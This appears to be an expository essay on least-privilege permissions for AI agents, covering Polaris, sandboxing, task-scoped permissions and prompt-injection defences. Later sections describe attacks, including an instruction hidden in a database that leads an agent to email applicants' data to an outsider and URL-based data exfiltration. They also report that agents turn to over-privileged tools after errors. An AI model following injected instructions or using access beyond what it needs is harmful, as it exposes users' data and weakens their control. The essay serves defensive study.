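If the tax program has shared its capability with a third program, the third program loses access too. Miller and colleagues trace this way of revoking access to 1974, and wrote partly to correct a common belief that capabilities could not be revoked. Revocation blocks only future requests, so the tax program keeps any entries it has already copied.

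### Granting a file by choosing it

Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, argued that users already do most of the work of handing out a separate capability for every file. To edit a letter, a user picks it from a list in a dialog box. On an ordinary system, the dialog box passes the letter's name to the word processor, which opens the letter with the user's full authority and could use that authority to open any of the user's other files. Yee proposed that the dialog box should belong to the operating system and give the word processor a capability for the chosen letter. The word processor would otherwise have access only to its own files and some scratch space. The user would pick the letter the same way as before.

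Email could work similarly. A user's choice of a name from the system's address book would let a program email that person and nobody else. Programs would then not need general network access, and a worm could not mail itself to strangers.

Yee calls this security by designation, and contrasts it with security by admonition, which relies on warnings and prompts. The program starts the request behind a prompt, so the user may have no idea why it appeared, whereas a user who picks a file has started the request and knows the reason. Web browsers have long handled uploads this way. A website receives the file the user picks and cannot look through the rest of the disk, though hardly anybody thinks of this as a security measure.

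Designation does not always work. A program that searches the whole disk needs access to all of it, and nobody will pick the files one by one. Yee suggested that users could grant such access by installing the program in a special folder. Phishing is harder, because the victim clicks on a link but does not choose the address behind it. The system therefore cannot reliably infer from the click where the victim meant to go, and Yee fell back on warnings.

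### Polaris

Marc Stiegler, Alan Karp, Yee and others tried the idea on ordinary software at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories. Their package, Polaris, ran on Windows XP without changing the operating system or the applications. It started each protected program in a separate Windows account with very few permissions. When the user double-clicked on a spreadsheet, Polaris made a copy that the account could reach and kept the copy and the original in sync. If the user then chose to open another file, Polaris replaced the program's dialog box with its own and gave the program only the file the user picked.

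A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but not the user's other files. Nobody had to revoke the program's access to the original, even after a crash, because Polaris did the copying and the restricted account never had permission to change it.

Of the first 24 people who tried Polaris, 20 found it comfortable enough for daily work with Microsoft Office and other programs, according to Yee. One Hewlett-Packard executive used it for several days without trouble before the researchers told him it was installed. Users should respond this way to a security measure that adds no extra steps, but 24 people is a small group, and the figure comes from one of the designers.

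*Aligning usability and security* (2006), a separate study of an early release of Polaris, found that usability problems remained, especially when participants had to make decisions about security, and that participants knowingly compromised their security to finish work faster. Polaris made this easy, because a user could right-click on a file and open it in the unprotected program, with all the user's permissions. The designers included this option so that nobody would get stuck, and some people needed it because many games and an encryption program would not run under Polaris.

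The two sets of results are compatible, because people seem to have accepted the protection when an ordinary click granted access but behaved like the office workers in the password studies when they had to stop and decide. Polaris also didn't restrict network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard had no plans to turn Polaris into a product, and nobody learned how well it would have worked over years of use by people with no interest in security.

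### Paying an invoice

Suppose a small company has $60,000 in the bank and wants an AI agent to pay a printer's invoice for $1,840. The table compares three ways to set this up.

| Design | What the agent can do | Worst loss | What the user will ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Read the invoice and draft a payment for a person to enter | A wrong payment, if the person copies the draft without checking | A connection to the bank, to save the typing |
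| The user's full bank and email access | Pay anybody, read and send any email, reset passwords by email | $60,000, plus whatever the email account can unlock | Very little, except perhaps an end to the bank's confirmation codes |
| One payee, at most $2,000 in total, until Friday | Pay the printer | $2,000, to a supplier who would probably refund it | The next supplier, or a higher limit for a larger bill |

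The last column matters most for erosion. A user who is tired of typing payments into the bank's website wants to delegate only that task, but if the bank offers only a full login, the user has to hand over the whole account. With the narrow grant, the user will soon want more too, but the next request is only for another supplier and another $2,000.

Granting permission need not add a step. A bookkeeper already opens the invoice, selects the supplier and clicks a button to pay. Accounts software could take the payee, the limit and the date from those choices, as Polaris used the user's choice of file in the dialog box.

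The limit works only if the bank, or a go-between that holds the login, enforces it. An agent that has the full login and an instruction to spend no more than $2,000 still has full access. The printer's account number should also come from the company's own list of suppliers, because if it comes from the invoice, a forged one can direct the money to a thief. Designation fails against phishing for much the same reason.

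### Would narrow grants hold up better?

The claim that least privilege resists erosion better than isolation depends on four assumptions: that requests for more access are small, that granting access is part of the task, that each grant limits the possible loss, and that grants can end. All four hold for the printer's invoice, but each can be disputed when the agent does more varied work.

An agent's requests for access can be small only if its tasks are small. Somebody who wants an agent to sort out ten years of correspondence has to give it access to the mailbox. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four assistants of the kind that OpenClaw made popular, which run on the user's own equipment and can work across files, email, calendars and online accounts. Pirch and colleagues say that the usefulness of these assistants is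 closely tied to the breadth of their features. Users who picked OpenClaw for that breadth are unlikely to accept permissions limited to one payee at a time. But much of the danger was unrelated to breadth. All four assistants checked access to files at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, a mistake that operating system designers learned to avoid long ago. Pirch and colleagues conclude that known techniques could fix many of the weaknesses, though some features remain insecure by design.

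The assumption about granting has a more basic problem. Yee's dialog box works because a person chooses the file, whereas people use agents partly to avoid choosing. A bookkeeper who tells an agent to deal with this month's invoices has not selected any of them. To set the agent's permissions, the bookkeeper can fill in a form, which is an extra step, or answer the agent's prompts, most of which people approve. Otherwise another program has to infer the permissions from the request.

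Limits on individual grants also add up. Suppose that 40 invoices arrive evenly over a 30-day month, that each gets its own $2,000 grant on arrival, and that the agent pays on the last day it can. The possible loss at any moment is then

Grants that last 30 days: 40 × $2,000 = $80,000

Grants that last 3 days: 40 × 3/30 × $2,000 = $8,000

The first figure is more than the company has in the bank, even though each grant was modest. The money could still go only to known suppliers, which is an advantage over the full login, but the dollar limit alone no longer protects much.

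Different kinds of permissions can be more dangerous in combination. An agent that can only read customer records or only send web requests is fairly safe, but one that can do both can leak the records. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name limiting such accumulated authority and checking permissions at the moment an agent uses a tool as the two main gaps in agent security.

Ending a grant is technically easy, as the go-between shows, but somebody has to know that the grant exists before they can withdraw it. CapDesk, an experimental desktop built on capabilities, met eight of Yee's ten guidelines for secure design, but missed the two about letting users see what access they had granted and take it back. An expiry date ends a grant without anyone having to remember it, as long as people don't renew every grant out of habit. Habitual renewal is one way that permission creep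 (the accumulation of permissions nobody withdraws) begins.

### Fewer prompts inside a boundary

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for its AI coding agent, Claude Code, that cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. Commands inside the sandbox can change files only in the current project folder, and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. Claude does not need to ask permission within these limits. If it tries to go beyond them, the user gets a prompt.

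This supports the assumption that people can grant access without constant interruptions, because one decision about the boundary replaces many about commands. But the figure comes from the company's own staff, and it counts only prompts, not how much harm the sandbox prevented or how many tasks it held up. The grant is also much broader than the one for the printer's invoice, since Claude gets the whole project folder even when the task is only to correct a spelling mistake.

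The reduction in prompts also doesn't solve the problem of inattention. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the sandbox removes 840 of the harmless ones, the user sees one dangerous prompt among 160, or about 0.6 per cent. That is six times the old share, but a user who approves everything will still be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The cloud version of Claude Code includes a grant much closer to a capability. Programmers keep shared code on services such as GitHub, where a normal login often allows changes to many projects. Anthropic keeps that login out of the sandbox and gives Claude a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example that Claude is changing only the branch (a separate line of work on the code) that the user configured, and then adds the real login. A hijacked agent could ruin that branch but could not steal the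 login. The programmer picks the project anyway, so the grant adds little or no work.

### Permissions computed for each task

In September 2026, Noyan, an independent researcher, tested whether software could infer permissions from a written request. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan argues that companies settled for role-based permissions because changing them for every task took too much staff time. An agent's task already arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the permissions in well under a second.

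Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three tests. The worker's department must be allowed to have it, a classifier must predict from the request that the task needs it, and it must not form a forbidden combination with another permission, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The classifier is a small language model that can run on a company's own machines. It receives the request before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot influence its prediction.

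The dataset contained 600 invented requests to six departments of an invented company. Each request was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

| Method | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
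|---|---|---|
| Department limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three tests | 84.4% | 23% |

The baseline overstates the system's benefit because few companies would give every agent every permission. Against a more realistic baseline, an agent with its department's permissions, the full system still removed 78 per cent of the exposure.

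The average task still had 4.85 points of exposure, but only 0.53 of those came from permissions it did not need. The system mostly erred by granting too little. In nearly a quarter of tasks, the agent lacked something it needed and would either have failed or had to ask a person for it. Like a request for an exception, such a request comes when the work has already stalled.

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lose a permission they needed, and at least 90 per cent of the permissions granted should be necessary, averaged across the 15 types. No configuration met both. Noyan tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, as the classifier. At its main setting, only 11 per cent of tasks lost a permission they needed, but it granted more unnecessary permissions.

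A better classifier might not help much, because some of the permissions were too coarse. Permission to read the database accounted for 34 per cent of the unnecessary exposure by weight. It covered both harmless and confidential records, so a task that needed only the harmless ones could read the confidential ones too. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by how sensitive the records are. A company would have to do this for its own systems and revise the split as they changed.

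The ban on dangerous combinations of permissions had no effect while the classifier was on, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested the ban as a backstop, with the classifier off and each agent holding all its department's permissions. The ban blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks. Those 28 tasks needed web requests, which the ban denied because the agents also had permission to read uploaded files, even though none of the tasks involved uploaded files. Blocking an agent only when it tried to use both permissions would avoid nearly all such failures, but Noyan designed that version without testing it.

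The experiment measures how much access the system removes when nobody is trying to deceive it, because all 600 requests were honest. The classifier relies on the text of the request, so Noyan expects it to grant permissions that the real task does not need if an attacker can add a sentence to that text.

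## How permissions widen and what narrow ones cost

Noyan's system works out an agent's permissions for each task, whereas most software keeps the permissions it was given. In 2011 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, checked 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not use. Most of the developers seem to have been trying to request the right ones, but Google often did not document which permission a function needed. Missing permissions would make an app fail and extra ones would not, so a developer who had to guess was better off requesting too many.

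More recent figures are much higher. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a count of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that automatically test and publish code, in which 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. They also cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, where accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The cloud figure needs some caution, because companies that sell security tools benefit from alarming numbers and an account may hold a permission for a rare emergency. Cloud providers also divide their services into thousands of separate permissions, so an administrator who holds all of them will only ever use a small share.

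Much of this excess is there from the first day, so it isn't erosion. For years GitHub let workflows modify a project's code by default, and most workflow authors never changed the setting.

People also remove narrow permissions that get in their way. Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, confines each program to what a written policy allows. When a new program fails under it, an administrator can correct the policy, which takes some expertise, or switch off enforcement with one short command. So many installation guides recommended switching it off that an engineer set up a website called Stop Disabling SELinux. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had similarly set up blanket rules for convenience, such as allowing every shell command. Auto mode ignores the rules it recognises as dangerous, because they would let the most damaging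 commands bypass the classifier.

### The arithmetic of permission creep

Permissions can pile up even in an organisation that regularly withdraws them. Suppose that a company grants 20 new permissions a month and withdraws 5 per cent of the standing ones. Then

next month's total = 0.95 × this month's total + 20

The total stops growing at 20 / 0.05 = 400, when withdrawals match new grants. A company that starts with no grants has 400 × (1 − 0.95^t) after t months, or 184 after one year and 337 after three. An audit at the end of the first year would find less than half the eventual total. Withdrawing 10 per cent a month instead of 5 would halve that total to 200.

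Expiry dates do far more. If every grant ends after seven days, the number standing at any time is

20 × 7/30 ≈ 5

This assumes that nobody renews a grant. If holders renew a share r of expiring grants, the average grant lasts 7/(1 − r) days. About nine grants are active at once if holders renew half of them, and about 47 if they renew nine in ten. At 99 in 100, the total reaches 467, which is more than the company had without any expiry dates. A one-click renewal button could easily push renewals that high.

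### Agents that use a stronger tool than they need

When an agent holds several permissions that would each do the job, least privilege depends partly on which one it uses. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios to test this choice. In one, an agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. Three of its tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and logs. The other three are more powerful and use other routes, such as writing directly to the database. Any of the six can finish the task, but the ordinary tools may return a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

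Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios while they still had an ordinary one to try. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but it turned to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. People in the studies of workarounds behaved similarly when the approved method stopped working.

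General safety training did not reliably reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools. Two models trained to refuse harmful requests became far less willing to carry them out, but one model's rate of unnecessary use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent of scenarios, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed specifically at tool choice lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 per cent.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried an easier remedy on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tried instructing the models to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools before turning to stronger ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most with both.

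| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate that Yang and colleagues had measured, but the improvement was smaller than it looks. That rate doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on the second attempt. With labels alone, the model mostly tried the ordinary tools and then used a powerful one anyway. Even under the best arrangement, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the tasks without a powerful tool.

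Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It seldom used a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and stopped to report them. Stopping is safe, but a user who needs the record changed today may then give the agent more access. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32 per cent.

Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can support outside enforcement but not replace it. Their results favour removing the powerful tools over asking an agent not to use them.

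Commercial products make it hard for users to set permissions precisely. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic decisions that they could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking.

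Withdrawing a permission can be harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it, and users could reopen them. When users can't withdraw permissions, each new one adds to the total. Researchers have not paid much attention to this problem either. Only six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

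### The cost in unfinished tasks

Narrow permissions take work to set up and keep up to date. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Even once configured, narrow permissions may prevent the agent from completing tasks it could otherwise do.

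The best-known strict design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to defend agents against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result. Another model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. CaMeL runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block an action that breaks a security policy. An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it cannot make the program send another email.

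The drawback is that CaMeL fixes the program before the notes are read. If the notes refer to a budget in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but CaMeL can do so only if the program allowed for it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan too early. On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate of five models by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points. Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so the test is unlikely to have been biased against CaMeL.

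The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) used it in *CapLite* to compare CaMeL with several newer designs on 15 open models, 13 of them small. The newer designs include Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, all from 2025, and the paper's own design, CapLite. The token counts measure how much text the models processed, and so roughly what each task cost to run.

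| Defence | What limits the agent | Tasks finished when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permitted actions, written by the model | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls, written by the model | 40.1% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist, written by the model | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
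| CapLite | Fixed rules and the details in the user's request | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | A program, written by the model | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |

On these models, the defences that stopped more attacks generally finished fewer tasks. Small models are bad at writing the programs that CaMeL needs. On one model, 68 per cent of attempts never produced a program that ran. *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, also reports that CaMeL completed only 30 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, with no successful attacks. People testing a competitor's design may not try hard to get the best out of it, but the stronger models' losses in the maintenance test suggest that even capable models lose some performance, though less than small ones.

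Checking each action as it comes up appears to interfere less with useful work. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a check of this kind reduced task success on AgentDojo from 86.6 to 79.7 per cent, and successful attacks from 4.3 to 0.5 per cent. In *NOMOS* (2026), a check that enforced a written policy lowered task success by 8.3 points on one group of AgentDojo tasks and stopped every attack, where 46.5 per cent had succeeded before. Limits on what agents could delegate lowered task success by 8.6 points in *Bounded Agents* (2026). Such checks can also be quick. An average task took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with the one in *ToolFence* (2026) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

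AgentDojo's tool filter is a simpler form of least privilege. Before the agent starts, a model chooses the tools that the task seems to need and removes the rest. The filter's effect on task success varies widely. It lowered success by 61.6 points in The Same Zero and by 20.8 in NOMOS, but in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), agents finished 69.7 per cent of tasks with the filter and 67.1 per cent without it. The tests used different setups, and the results depend heavily on whether the filter removes a tool that the agent will need halfway through.

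Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Adapting Herley's comparison of costs and harms, a defence is worth having if

q × (fall in attack success) × H > (fall in task success) × v

where q is the share of tasks that contain an attack, H is the loss from a successful one, and v is the value of a finished task. Suppose that one task in a thousand contains an attack and a finished task is worth $5. The defence in NOMOS then pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than

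(0.083 × $5) / (0.001 × 0.465) ≈ $900

For CapLite on the 15 open models, the figure is about $9,400. One stolen mailbox could cost a company more than either amount, but the person waiting for the agent to finish may not bear that loss.

CaMeL is harder to justify for GPT-5.5. None of 949 attacks succeeded against the model even without CaMeL, in a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents. That result suggests CaMeL would leave some tasks unfinished and prevent no attacks, but they warn against this conclusion because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large public test. Still, a company that looks only at its own records will see the failed tasks every week and perhaps never see an attack. It would have much the same reason to loosen the controls as a plant manager has to connect an isolated network.

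### Elastic least privilege

The permissions an assistant needs can also change from one request to the next. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding assistant that summarises the open issues of one GitHub project, a task that needs two read-only tools. If the user logs in with a common type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them on every project the user can access. A token limited to reading that one project would be much safer, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a bug, which that token would not allow.

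One proposal, called elastic least privilege, starts an agent with a small set of permissions and lets it borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each borrowed permission uses part of a budget that slowly refills. When the time or the budget runs out, the system takes the permission back whether or not the agent cooperates.

The price depends on the power of the permission and on what else the agent has had access to. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write has 3, and administrative control has 9. The system also tracks three risky properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change or send something outside. Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests,

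cost per minute = s × (total weight of the borrowed permissions)

where s is 1.5 when the session has one of the risky properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the remaining one, whatever the budget. It also remembers a property after the permission behind it has ended, because the agent may still have the data.

Suppose the assistant has read untrusted public comments and now has to fix the code. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change it introduces a second risky property, so the two together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes uses 240 units. The assistant would use only 93, including a small surcharge, if it read for six minutes, added write access for another six, and then returned everything.

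In a simulated attack, an agent follows a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains temporary access to eight private projects, one a minute, until its remaining budget is too small to add another. The system then sends the owner a single request for access to 22 more projects, which would look very odd during a task to summarise comments. The system blocks every attempt to publish and revokes all eight permissions when the budget runs out. The parameters are illustrative, so the simulation shows how the design is meant to work, not how well it would work in practice.

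Reading a secret takes seconds, so the budget limits an agent's access but not necessarily the harm. The system also has to control every way the agent can act, and somebody has to label the risky properties correctly. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need an exception or a trusted way of cleaning the code first. Showing the agent how much of the budget its choices would use may not help much on its own, since the October test found that labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools.

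The design makes permission creep more deliberate. The system suggests that the owner make a permission permanent if the agent keeps borrowing it, and remove a permanent permission if it goes unused. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, not that holding it permanently is safe. An owner who approves each suggestion because the last one caused no trouble would repeat the pattern that Vaughan found at NASA. An owner whose agent keeps stopping for lack of budget can also raise the budget.

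### Harmless permissions that combine

A more basic objection is that least privilege is applied to permissions one at a time, while the harm often comes from a combination. The number of combinations rises much faster than the number of permissions. Five permissions form 10 pairs, and 400 form 79,800. Expiry dates help here too, because they reduce the number of permissions held at once, but a single task may need both permissions in a dangerous pair at the same time.

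Several agents can also form a dangerous combination that no single one of them holds. Imagine an engineering agent that may write to a shared folder and a finance agent that may read the folder and approve payments. Neither list of permissions looks excessive, but somebody who controls the engineering agent may be able to influence payments through a file. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes to look for such paths before anyone puts the agents to work. The method links two agents if one can write something that the other reads, or if they can communicate directly, and if their permissions also span a large enough distance in the organisation. For two resources, this distance is

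F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive the resources are, and D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. D is 0 for the whole company and 1 for a division. With F at 1, two resources in different divisions are 0.5 apart, and two in separate departments of one division are 0.125 apart. The company chooses how large a distance matters. Everything an agent could reach by following the links then counts towards its "effective autonomy".

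Parisel presents this as a supplement to least privilege. The method is deliberately cautious, since a link shows only that one agent could influence another. If many agents share folders, it may produce more warnings than anyone can investigate, and raising the threshold to reduce them could hide a real path.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the danger in a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications, and hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

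Their remedy passes data between agents separately from instructions, and it stopped every attack in their tests. It also lowered task success in the maintenance tasks by an average of 3.2 points, on top of the 21.6 already lost with CaMeL. Noyan found that bans on dangerous pairs can block legitimate tasks too. The objection can be answered, but each answer makes the agent somewhat less useful.

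### Services that lend their own reach

A narrow permission to use a service may give an agent much of what the service can do, as OpenAI's package server did. Even permission to read web pages can let an agent send data out, because an attacker can get it to request an address that contains stolen data, and the attacker's server receives the data with the request. Xu and colleagues tried to make agents fetch an attacker's address in 168 tests. The attack worked 85 times without a defence and 69 times with IPIGuard, which lets agents use approved reading tools freely. It never worked against CapLite, which refuses any web address that the user's request does not contain.

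Least privilege should apply to the service as well. The service should act with the permissions of the person whose task it is carrying out, rather than its own, and connect only to what its job requires. This works less well for a service that must reach almost anything, such as a search tool. CapLite's rule also blocks harmless links that the agent finds in an email, even though following such links is often part of the job.

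The reply also requires work from the owner of every service that an agent may use. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A company can inspect the few it depends on most, but a user who connects a new tool to finish a task quickly will usually have to accept its permissions without checking them.
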